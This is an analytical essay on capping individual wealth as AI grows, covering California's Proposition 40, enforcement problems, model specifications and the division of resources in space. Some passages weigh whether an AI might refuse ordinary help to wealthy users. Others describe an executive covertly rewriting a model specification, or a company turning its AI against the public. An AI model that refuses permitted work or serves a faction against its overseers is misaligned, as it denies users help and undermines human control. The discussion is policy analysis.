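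Fines are a weaker deterrent under a cap. If the founder valued the $10 billion stake at $6 billion, Proposition 40 would have added a penalty of 40% of the $200 million in unpaid tax, or $80 million. Under the cap, the same false valuation would hide $4 billion, and a 40% penalty would be $1.6 billion. But the founder could legally own only $100 million, so beyond that amount the law would have to rely on prison or a ban on running companies.

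AI companies' share prices can also change a great deal between the valuation and the payment. If the founder's shares fell by 90%, the 5% tax would take half of the remaining $1 billion. Under the cap, the founder would owe $9.9 billion, far more than they had left. A workable cap would have to set the bill as a number of shares instead of a dollar amount, or adjust the bill when the founder sold the shares.

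### Selling a fifth of a company

Selling shares usually triggers tax on capital gains. Founders' shares typically cost them almost nothing, so federal and Californian taxes could take about 37% of the proceeds. To raise $500 million after tax, the founder would have to sell about $795 million of shares, or 1.6% of the company. Proposition 40 also let people pay in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. On $500 million, the charges would total $75 million.

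A cap on everyone makes buyers harder to find, because the people who could afford a large holding would be over the limit themselves. According to Proposition 40's text, California has around 200 billionaires with $2 trillion between them. A $100 million cap would take about $1.98 trillion of that, more than 18 times what Anthropic raised when it listed. Pension funds, index funds, foreign investors and people below the limit would have to buy it. If selling 1% of a company lowered its share price by 1%, the founder's sale would lower it by about a fifth, and ordinary savers who held the same shares would lose money too. The government could spread the sales over ten years, but founders would then keep much of their control during the years that most worry supporters of a cap.

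The founder would also have little reason to seek a good price. Under a 5% tax, a higher price would let them sell fewer shares, but under the cap they would end up with $100 million either way. They might therefore sell cheaply to an ally who promised to vote as instructed. The government could prevent this by taking the shares and auctioning them itself.

Proposition 40 offered a somewhat similar arrangement to people whose tax bill exceeded the value of their publicly traded assets. They could have signed a contract giving the state 5% of whatever they later took out of their private holdings. Under a cap, the state's portion would be about 99%, so the founder might never take anything out.

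### Separating votes from value

Mark Zuckerberg's response to Proposition 40 suggests how quickly a company can protect its founder's control. He feared that a tax bill of roughly $12 billion would force him to sell some of the shares that give him most of Meta's votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). After he told the board that he might leave the state, Meta agreed to create a new class of non-voting shares. In return, he promised to live for eight years wherever the company had its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California* reports that he could sell 20% of his new shares immediately, equal to 10% of his economic stake. His fortune is about $240 billion, so that sale would cover the expected tax bill, even after tax on his gains, without reducing his votes.

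These shares wouldn't let him keep control under a $100 million cap, because he would still have to give up over $100 billion in voting shares. But a board could issue the kind of high-vote shares Bostrom describes. The founder in the example, left with 0.2% of the company, would need about 500 votes per share to keep half the votes.

Proposition 40 presumed that people owned at least as large a share of a private company as their share of its votes. Someone with 3% of a $50 billion company and 30% of its votes would have owed a 5% tax on $15 billion, or $750 million, which is half of what the 3% was worth. The owner could have overturned the presumption with strong evidence and a certified appraisal.

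The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the measure, warned that this rule could break up controlling interests. SFGATE's *The architects of California's wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* reports that critics also feared officials might apply it to listed companies, though one critic accepted that the drafters hadn't intended this. Someone who wants to limit power would see breaking up controlling interests as an advantage. A cap that counted votes in this way would be much harder to avoid by inventing new kinds of shares.

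### Leaving the country

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the founder would have to give up citizenship to escape a federal cap. Existing law taxes rich people who do this as if they had sold everything the day before they gave it up, at up to 23.8% of their gains. Senator Warren's wealth tax bill would instead charge 40% of net worth above $50 million. Even after paying that, the founder could leave with about $6 billion, 60 times what they could keep by staying.

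A cap would need an exit charge close to 100%, and the government would have to collect it before the person left the country. Courts might object that such a charge interfered with the right to leave. The charge also couldn't reach an ambitious founder who moved abroad while their company was still worth very little.

The best evidence on how wealth taxes affect migration comes from Scandinavia. In *Taxing top wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2026) used administrative records to follow rich people and their businesses. Their comparison of three large reforms in Sweden and Denmark is described in an earlier version of the study. They found that a one-point increase in the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Many of those who left owned businesses that then suffered, but in the 2025 version the researchers estimate the resulting loss of jobs across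 the economy at only about 0.02%.

This is reassuring about modest taxes, but an average can hide the departure of a few very important people. Slides for *Wealth Taxation and Migration Patterns of the Wealthy* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2023) quote the Swedish politician Bengt Westerberg, who complained that the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and H&M had all moved abroad. If AI founders left in the same way, the country with the cap could lose influence over them without reducing their power.

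### Relatives, trusts and loans

Proposition 40 treated a married couple as one taxpayer and counted most of what their dependants owned. If someone gave away assets worth more than $1 million after 15 October 2025, the assets still counted as the giver's. Trusts that a living billionaire had funded also owed the tax. Taxpayers couldn't deduct loans from relatives, or charitable pledges made after 15 October 2025, from their wealth.

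These rules had to work only once, but enforcing a permanent cap would require tracking gifts for decades, including those people made before they were rich. Suppose the founder gave ten relatives 1% of the company each when it was worth $5 million. Each gift would have been worth $50,000, an amount few laws would restrict. If the company grew to $50 billion, each stake would be worth $500 million. The relatives would have to surrender most of that, but together with the founder they could legally keep $1.1 billion, or 2.2% of the company. A limit on whole families would prevent this, but it would punish people for the success of relatives they might never see.

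Borrowing can weaken a cap because debts reduce net worth. Someone with $100 million could borrow $900 million and own $1 billion of voting shares while staying within the cap. Exempting some assets makes the problem worse. Proposition 40 excluded real estate that people owned directly but let them deduct loans for which they were personally liable. On that wording alone, the founder could have borrowed $9 billion, bought office towers and reported a taxable fortune of $1 billion. A general rule let officials ignore transactions made largely to avoid the tax, and they would presumably have used it here. A cap would need either a similar rule or no exemptions.

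### From a few percent to 100%

Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had wealth taxes in 1990, but only four still did in 2017. Governments that repealed them often complained of low revenue, high administrative costs and capital moving abroad. Exemptions were one reason revenue was low. From 1997, Sweden exempted the controlling owners of many listed companies, while people with a house and some savings could still owe the tax. Sweden abolished the tax in 2007. Germany valued real estate at 1964 prices but shares at current prices. Its constitutional court ruled in 1995 that this was unequal treatment, and politicians let the tax lapse rather than revalue every building.

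A cap of $100 million would avoid one of these problems, since few middle-class homeowners would come near it. But the pressure to exempt controlling owners would be much greater, because a cap threatens their control directly and a 1% tax mostly doesn't.

No country has tested anything close to a 100% rate on large fortunes in a modern market economy. Denmark once had one of the highest wealth tax rates in the world (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Inequality*, 2017), but it was only about 2.2% a year. Extending the Scandinavian migration estimate to a 100-point increase would mean losing 200% of wealthy taxpayers, which is impossible, so the relationship must change at some point, and the data don't show where. A person who earns 5% a year on their wealth and pays a 1% wealth tax still gets richer and may decide that moving isn't worth the trouble, but a person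 at the cap can't get richer by staying and would have only personal reasons to do so, such as family, friends and liking the country.

Proposition 40 never took effect, but it might have provided some evidence on higher rates. Its 5% tax would have applied to the whole fortune and phased in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so the bill would have risen from nothing to $55 million over that range, an average of 55 cents for each additional dollar of wealth. Economists could have checked how many people reported fortunes just below $1 billion.

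### What happened to Proposition 40

A healthcare workers' union and several economists announced the tax in October 2025, hoping to raise $100 billion to replace federal healthcare funding that Congress had cut. Billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026 would have owed 5% of their net worth as of 31 December 2026. The residence date would have caught those who left during the campaign, but the October announcement gave them more than two months to move before it.

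A Stanford study cited in CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* estimated that people who had already left California, including Google's co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, had taken about $540 billion out of the proposed tax's reach, or 30% of the wealth of the state's billionaires. The study concluded that the tax might raise only $30 billion. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz still supported the measure and pointed out that California had attracted more venture funding since its introduction.

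The 30% loss and the Scandinavian 2% measure different things. Billionaires could avoid California's one-off tax completely with a single well-timed move to another state. The Stanford figure also measures wealth instead of people. Brin's fortune alone was more than two-fifths of the total, at $231 billion according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*.

Opponents warned that the state would lose the income tax these people paid. The official analysis in the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers* estimated that the tax would raise tens of billions of dollars and reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. Even if the tax had raised only $30 billion, the income tax losses would have taken more than 30 years to reach that amount.

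Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure early. In June 2026 the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but his office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that wealthy opponents donated $378.4 million, while the Yes campaign raised $33.5 million. Some of the opponents' money went to two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, either of which could have cancelled the tax by winning more votes. The rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures, leaving little to answer opponents' advertisements, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*.

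Billionaires gave $159 million to support Proposition 42, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The campaign for the measure presented it as protecting pensions and retirement savings, although Proposition 40 exempted nearly all of these.

On 3 November, voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. They also rejected Proposition 41 but passed Proposition 42 with just over 51%. Proposition 42 bars new taxes on personal property such as shares, business interests and intellectual property, but not on real estate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026). It also prohibits retroactive taxes except in a declared emergency, so a future tax couldn't easily use a backdated residence rule.

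Los Angeles Times' *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026) attributes Proposition 40's defeat less to money than to opposition from prominent Democrats, Planned Parenthood and several unions, which made it easier for moderate voters to vote no. On the same day, Washington state voters chose by 58% to 42% to keep a 9.9% tax on incomes above $1 million, with their Democratic governor's support. But the effects of money and Democratic opposition in California are hard to separate, because billionaires paid for many of the advertisements that carried the Democrats' warnings. A poll just before the vote found 46% in favour of Proposition 40, so a better-funded Yes campaign might have won.

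The California Budget Center had expected lawsuits over the backdated residence rule. Under the measure, judges would have had to move its dates forward if they found them unlawful, which could have let even more people escape the tax. The measure was defeated, so the courts had no tax to rule on. Truthout's *Taxing the Wealthy in California Got Harder* describes organisers' plans for another ballot measure but no lawsuit against Proposition 42. The union has said it may try again in 2028, and a lawyer quoted in Hindustan Times argues that a single constitutional amendment could both lift the ban and impose a tax.

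### Cheaper audits and cheaper avoidance

AI could help tax authorities most where the information exists but takes too long to read. Rich people often own assets through partnerships that own other partnerships, and an auditor may need months to work out who gets the money. In 2023 the IRS said it would use AI to help choose which large partnerships to audit, starting with 75 that had more than $10 billion in assets on average. Perhaps 10,000 Americans have more than $100 million, so a government could afford to have AI systems check every transaction they report. Proposition 40 gave officials ten years to challenge a return, so they could have examined 2026 returns with AI from the mid-2030s.

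But AI can't read records that a foreign bank refuses to share. Officials also have to persuade a court, while the owner of a fortune needs only one arrangement that avoids the cap. An AI adviser could find one by comparing every country's trust laws and tax treaties, cheaply enough for someone with $110 million as well as someone with $10 billion. Before voting on a draft law, legislators could use the same kind of system to search it for gaps, such as the one involving loans and real estate.

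AI could also make it easier for wealthy people to leave the country. A founder who depends on 2,000 engineers may not be able to persuade them to move abroad, but one whose company runs mostly on AI labour would instead need computing power, electricity and a friendly government. AI seems likely to help authorities trace and value wealth more than it helps owners hide it, but also to make emigration a bigger problem than it has been for past wealth taxes.

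### The loss of privacy

Proposition 40 would have required every Californian who files a tax return to declare either that they were worth no more than $1 billion or how much they owed. Most people could do this easily, but checking the declarations is more intrusive, because investigators also have to look at relatives, friends and employees who may be holding assets for somebody else. A permanent cap could lead to a register of what large numbers of people own, most of whom would never come near the limit.

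Such records can leak. An IRS contractor, Charles Littlejohn, gave ProPublica the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The 3.4% "true tax rate" that Marquis cites came from those records. Supporters of a cap may think the public was entitled to that figure, but kidnappers and blackmailers could also use a list of valuable belongings, and a government could use it to pressure its critics.

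Governments and courts balance financial transparency and privacy differently. Norway lets its citizens look up one another's income and wealth, but tells people who has looked them up. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 that giving the general public access to registers of company owners intruded too far on privacy. A cap could work with a confidential register, as income tax does now. Investigators would still need to search it with AI, and the system they used to find billionaires' hidden shares could also be used to find other people's savings.

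### Whether a cap has to come early

The wealth of California's billionaires grew from $300 billion in 2011 to more than $2 trillion in 2025, according to the text of Proposition 40, so they have more to spend on resisting a tax. Opponents of Proposition 40 spent about 0.4% of the $100 billion it was supposed to raise. The same proportion of the $1.98 trillion that a $100 million cap would take would be about $7.5 billion.

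That supports passing a cap before AI makes the largest fortunes much larger. Early enforcement would also be easier because founders would have less stock to sell, the market could absorb the sales, and their companies would still depend on employees who didn't want to move. Once AI ended that dependence, a government might no longer be able to collect from the companies' owners.

But the vote doesn't show that the wealthy are already too powerful to tax. Besides the result in Washington, Colorado voters approved higher taxes on large incomes, and California's own voters extended an existing tax on high earners. These taxes fall on income, which authorities already measure, and none of them threatens anyone's control of a company.

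Trying too early can also backfire. Supporters of Proposition 40 lost a tax that would have left founders with 95% of their wealth, and Proposition 42 is now an obstacle to the next attempt. A legislature that wanted to keep a cap possible could start by requiring companies to name their real owners, agreeing on how to value private shares and strengthening the exit tax. Each of these steps would improve ordinary tax collection even without a cap. But founders would also see that a cap might be coming, and some would leave before it did.

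## A cap as a value built into AI or into the long-run division of resources

A cap on wealth could be set by means other than tax law. A developer could train its AI to refuse to help anyone gain power beyond a certain point. An AI that had to balance many people's wishes, such as one advising governments on how to share a vast new supply of energy, could limit how much any one person received. Governments could also agree on a maximum per person before anyone divides up resources that nobody owns yet, most of which are in space.

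A developer could add a refusal to its model specification within weeks. Some AI researchers expect that within a few decades people will have to decide how to divide up space, and think that decision could be permanent.

### What AI systems already refuse to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published a model specification for Claude, which it calls a constitution. The constitution contains a short list of things Claude must never do, whoever asks. One is helping a person or group seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests, even from Anthropic itself, as human soldiers and officials might have done.

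In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether someone's power is legitimate. It considers whether they are gaining it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Building better products is one of Anthropic's examples of a fair method, so a founder who makes $10 billion or even $1 trillion by selling something people want passes the fairness test. The constitution sets no limit on anyone's wealth, and Claude may help such a founder get richer.

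OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't set a cap on individual wealth or spending either. OpenAI rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life. According to a comment under Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies*, under the Spec models also shouldn't enforce law or morality, for instance as vigilantes. An AI that refused to work for rich people who had broken no law would come close to doing so.

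A wealth limit would also be hard for an AI to apply. It often has little information about a user beyond what they provide, and someone buying control of a company needs ordinary documents such as a valuation, a loan agreement and a letter to shareholders. If the AI refused everyone worth more than $100 million, it couldn't help them pay their taxes or give the money away. A billionaire could also switch to a rival's AI or run a freely available model that didn't have the rule. And a developer that decided how rich its customers could become would itself hold a great deal of unaccountable power.

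An AI could more easily support a cap that a legislature had passed. If it obeyed the law, it wouldn't forge a valuation or hide shares in a relative's name, so owners who relied on AI accountants and lawyers would find it harder to cheat. But it could still help them find legal ways around the cap.

### Whom an AI obeys

Scott Alexander is more interested in whose orders an AI follows first. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he wonders whether anyone is asking the American government to check what model specifications tell an AI to do when its developer and the government disagree. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could easily get companies to rank the government above themselves in those specifications today, and that this might matter enormously later.

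Whom the most capable AI systems obey could matter more than tax law, because a tax works only if the government can collect it. Like Trammell and Patel, Alexander thinks voters may be more willing to tax the rich after AGI. Those voters could still get a wealth tax if the systems obeyed an elected government, but if the systems obeyed a company, its owners might be able to ignore the tax.

But an AI that obeyed whoever ran the government would also help a president who wanted to stay in office illegally. Requiring the AI to follow the constitution and the courts would guard against this better, although judges would need a way to give AI systems instructions that a president couldn't block.

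A powerful insider might also rewrite the specification. In a comment under Lermen's essay, Alexander argues that this would be very hard for a chief executive such as Sam Altman. The executive would have to replace the team that trains the models to behave with equally competent loyalists, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone telling the government. His company would also need a lead so large that nobody else could stop it.

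Other commenters were less reassured. One suggested that an executive could quietly keep the ability to publish official updates to the specification and use that ability at the last moment. Another believed that a whole company could turn its AI against the public more easily than one executive could turn it against the company.

Alexander also quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In one of its endings, billionaires become trillionaires but remain "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". A wealth cap would not limit that circle's power, since its members might be officials with ordinary savings.

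### A limit on what one person can receive

An AI that had to divide resources among many people could try to do as much good as possible without giving anyone more than a fixed amount. In symbols, it would

maximise b₁(x₁) + b₂(x₂) + … + bₙ(xₙ)

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ R, and xᵢ ≤ c for every person i

Here xᵢ is what person i receives, bᵢ(xᵢ) is how much they benefit from it, R is the total available, and c is the cap. Without the cap, the AI might give everything to whoever benefited most from each unit. Robert Nozick called such a person a utility monster.

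For example, ten people might share 100 units of resources. Nine of them get one unit of benefit from each unit, and the tenth gets three.

| Cap per person | Tenth person receives | Other nine receive in total | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 140 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | 60 |

The cap forbids sacrificing everyone else for one person, even when that would produce the most benefit. A cap of ten units forces an equal division. Any lower cap leaves resources unused, and a cap of five leaves half of them unused.

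The rule doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. With a cap of 20, the AI could give 20 units each to four of the nine and nothing to the other five, and the total benefit would still be 140. A designer who wanted nobody left out would also have to set a minimum.

The cap greatly reduces total benefit in this example because the tenth person's benefit never levels off. Most goods help less and less as people get more of them. If every doubling of a person's resources added the same benefit, and the tenth person still benefited three times as strongly as the others, an AI without a cap would give that person 25 units and everyone else about eight. A cap of 20 would then reduce total benefit by no more than losing one of the 100 units would. The cap would hardly be needed, however, because the AI would already spread resources widely.

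A designer could instead limit how much weight the AI gives to each person's wishes. Such a limit would matter for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Commenters discussing *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, complained that current plans for AI rarely mention this proposal. If the AI added up the strength of people's wishes, a fanatic could outweigh a thousand moderate people. A limit on each person's weight would prevent this but wouldn't limit wealth. If most people were happy for someone to own a galaxy, an AI that gave everyone equal weight might allow it.

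### Buying other people's galaxies

The most detailed recent proposal for dividing up space accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The scenario describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan to governments but does not predict it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

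The scenario's epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what comes after. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. Rich people buy claims with what they own on Earth, and some end up with the galaxies of many other people. If the claims are permanent and enforced, which many people doubt, a fortune from before AGI could become a holding that lasts for billions of years.

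How far this would go depends on the price of a galaxy. Spacecraft could eventually reach about as much matter as 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way contain, or two galaxies for each of 10 billion people. If these galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, roughly $500 trillion, each would cost about $25,000. The table shows what two fortunes could buy at that price and at lower ones.

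| Price of a galaxy | Price of one person's two galaxies | Part of all galaxies $10 billion buys | Part Musk's $890 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $50,000 | 0.002% | 0.18% |
| $2,500 | $5,000 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| $250 | $500 | 0.2% | 18% |

A commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people's claims to galaxies. At $25,000 a galaxy, buying every claim would take everything people own. People in the scenario would also have little need to sell, since each person's yearly payment from the government reaches $1.6 million by 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. By comparison, Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s were far poorer.

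But a small minority of sellers would be enough. If one person in 100 sold for $500, a buyer could get all their galaxies for $50 billion, about 6% of Musk's present fortune, and would own 100 million times an equal share. Such low prices are plausible, since the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away and many people might prefer to have the money now. A later government might call the sales unfair and cancel them, but only if it were still stronger than the buyers.

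### Shares that nobody can sell

One critic of the epilogue considers Plan A better than almost any future we are likely to get, but objects to accepting a permanent underclass as part of it. Even if the poorest people were rich by today's standards, they could never catch up. The critic also worries that people who expect AGI to freeze the distribution of wealth will have strong reason to take reckless risks beforehand and to oppose safety rules that might delay their gains.

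The supplement describes a similar danger, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the crucial years competing for position. The epilogue proposes reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic doubts that this would help much, because a reward for altruism is easy to game and most people would rather have wealth they can count on.

The critic's main remedy is to give everyone a share and ban them from selling it, borrowing against it or granting thousand-year leases on it. Most countries already ban organ sales, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits. The supplement itself suggests a waiting period before people can sell. A total ban would be the strictest possible cap, because nobody could hold more than an equal share.

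The ban would also block trades that benefit both sides. Someone uninterested in space might gladly swap two galaxies for a house by the sea. The critic replies that we already stop people from selling themselves into slavery, even willingly, because the sale would bind them for the rest of their lives. That reply is stronger if people live for billions of years, since a person who sells at 40 is deciding for someone vastly older. But it is rather weak when someone wants to sell one galaxy and keep the other.

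People would also look for ways around the ban. An owner could keep the title to a galaxy but promise to follow a buyer's instructions about how to use it. Courts would have to distinguish such an owner from one who only takes advice, and AI lawyers could draft agreements that fit either description.

Allowing sales but limiting purchases would block fewer trades than a complete ban. If 10 billion people each started with an equal share and nobody could hold more than 1,000, people who didn't want their galaxies could sell them, and there would still be at least 10 million owners, each with at most a ten-millionth of the total. This looks better than a ban to anyone who worries mainly about power, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the inequality is itself unfair.

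### Allocating space in stages

The critic also suggests leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now and decide later, through a competition or a civic process, how to allocate each further shell of 1,000 light-years. The supplement mentions the similar idea of distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

Dividing space in shells would leave far more of the decision for later. If stars were spread evenly, the first 1,000 light-years would contain only a thousandth of the stars within 10,000. Because the Milky Way is flat, the figure is probably closer to a hundredth. An unfair first round would therefore give away little compared with what remained, and people could correct the rules before the next round.

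But the winners of the first round could use their resources to win the second. They could make themselves more intelligent or train better AI negotiators, and after a few rounds they might own nearly everything. To prevent this, later rounds would have to favour people who owned less, and those who owned a lot would oppose that, as billionaires oppose wealth taxes now. The critic thinks this design problem can be solved, but lawmakers haven't solved it yet.

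### Copies and descendants

Any per-person cap gives people a reason to create more people. If a computer could run a copy of someone's mind, a person who made 10 billion copies before the division would collect about half of everything. Someone could also raise an enormous number of children certain to vote as their parent wished. Alexander sees a similar problem with a universal basic income, since taxpayers can't let one person have a million children and then pay for all of them.

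A law could count a person and all their copies as one owner. This would work at first, when the copies were nearly identical. After a century apart, they would be distinct people with different friends, memories and ambitions, but a million of them would still split one share. If the law then gave each of them a full share, people could still get rich by making copies, only more slowly.

The law could instead give shares only to people alive on a certain date. Nobody could gain by making copies after that date, but everyone born later would depend on gifts and inheritances. Alexander expects that the widest gap a thousand years after AGI may be between generations, because people alive at the beginning will have had centuries longer to invest. Allocating shares in stages would give later generations something, but each round would reward whoever had made the most copies since the last one.

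A limit on each family line would help with both problems. A person, their copies and their descendants could together hold no more than a set amount, so creating more people would divide that amount instead of increasing it. But someone would inherit a smaller limit because a distant ancestor had many children, which seems hard to justify to them. The limit would also give governments a reason to record everyone's ancestry forever.

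### Projects too large for one share

If 10 billion people have equal shares, a project that uses 1% of all resources needs 100 million people to contribute everything they own. If each gives only a tenth, it needs a billion. The large-projects objection applies here too, with far more people to persuade. A strict ban on transferring shares could stop them from pooling resources even if they all agreed.

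Still, 1% of all resources would be 200 million galaxies. A person with two galaxies would own hundreds of billions of stars and could pay for anything humans have ever seriously planned. One person's equal share of the Sun's energy alone would be about 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today. A cap at this level would prevent almost nothing one person could want to build, so the objection is much weaker here than for rocket companies on Earth.

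Very large owners still have an advantage in funding projects that benefit everyone. Suppose a research project would produce benefits worth 100 times its cost, shared among owners in proportion to their resources. An owner with a ten-billionth of all resources would get back one hundred-millionth of what they contributed, and would do better to let others pay. An owner with 10% would get back ten times their contribution and would fund the project alone. But a government could get the same result by taxing everyone.

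Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives scientific research and defence against aliens as examples of such public goods, and suggests that compulsory taxes may be the best way to fund them. But distance would make these taxes hard to enforce from Earth. If a colony in the Andromeda galaxy stopped paying, people on Earth would not find out for about 2.5 million years.

Contracts would have the same problem. A person on Earth might agree to use some resources for a purpose that someone in Andromeda cares about, in exchange for a similar favour. If the other side cheated, the person on Earth would keep their promise for millions of years before finding out.

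The AI Futures Project's supplement briefly mentions a possible solution, which Forethought develops. Every spacecraft that founds a colony would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anything else in the colony and stop any other spacecraft from leaving without its own nightwatchman. It would prevent people from seizing others' resources, from creating suffering on an enormous scale and, if physics allows it, from destroying the universe. It could also enforce contracts and perhaps collect taxes.

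Nightwatchmen could enforce a cap in the same way, but that would go beyond the narrow role Forethought has in mind for them. Forethought would probably oppose having nightwatchmen at all without very strong guarantees that they would stick to that role. A flaw shared by every nightwatchman would endanger all the colonies at once, but giving them different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

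They would also protect whatever division of property existed when the spacecraft left. If a few people owned most galaxies by then, no revolution could take them back. An equal division would be just as secure, but it wouldn't prevent tyranny, because a cruel person with two galaxies could rule over trillions of people in them. Bans on slavery and torture, which the epilogue includes, would protect those people better than a lower cap would.

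### Whether more is always better

Zvi Mowshowitz is content for other people to own galaxies as long as he has a very good life. That makes sense if extra resources eventually add little to a person's life. Someone with a beautiful home, perfect health and every entertainment they could want loses little when a neighbour acquires another thousand galaxies. The main reason for a cap would then be fear of the neighbour's power.

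The critic of the epilogue thinks the benefit keeps rising, because more resources let a person live longer. Living and thinking use energy, and anyone can reach only a finite supply. A person with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as a person with one. If 20 people took 99% of everything, everyone else might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. That difference would matter to the people who ran out of energy first, even though both spans sound like forever to us.

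If that is right, unequal ownership does far more harm to people with small shares, but one common argument for a cap fails. Robeyns's case for using excess wealth to meet people's needs assumes that the excess does nothing for its owner. If every galaxy adds the same number of years, transferring one takes exactly as much from the owner as it gives the recipient, so the total doesn't change. An AI that maximised total benefit would be indifferent between equal shares and one person owning everything.

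Supporters of a cap would then have to argue that fairness matters in itself, that years are worth more to people who have fewer of them, or that nobody should have so much power. All three views are reasonable, but an AI would act on them only if its designers had built them in.

### Fixing the wrong limit, or none

A permanent cap would also preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote it. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, and that people who settle space could copy ours irreversibly. The most obvious risk is a mistake about who counts as a person. If AI systems were conscious and the rule gave shares only to humans, it could leave the great majority of minds with nothing.

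People may also decide too quickly. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed how to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. They had no maps, and people hadn't yet agreed that he had found a new continent.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Nightwatchmen could similarly change their rules after a vote, or switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that delaying decisions about space by a year loses only about one part in five billion of what we could otherwise use.

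Delaying the division of resources in space is safe only if nobody takes them in the meantime. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so a company that captured a millionth of it would have 20 million times what we use now. *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* argues that Earth's whole economy couldn't compete with the owner of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, a country that seized unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. If anyone could keep whatever they reached first, people might also waste enormous amounts of energy on getting there faster.

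A temporary ban on new claims would prevent this, and it would be a stricter cap than any tax campaigner has proposed, since nobody could take anything. Governments would have to enforce it against whoever was ready to build the first large solar collectors, possibly including themselves. If the ban expired before governments agreed on a replacement, whoever was best prepared to launch would get the most.
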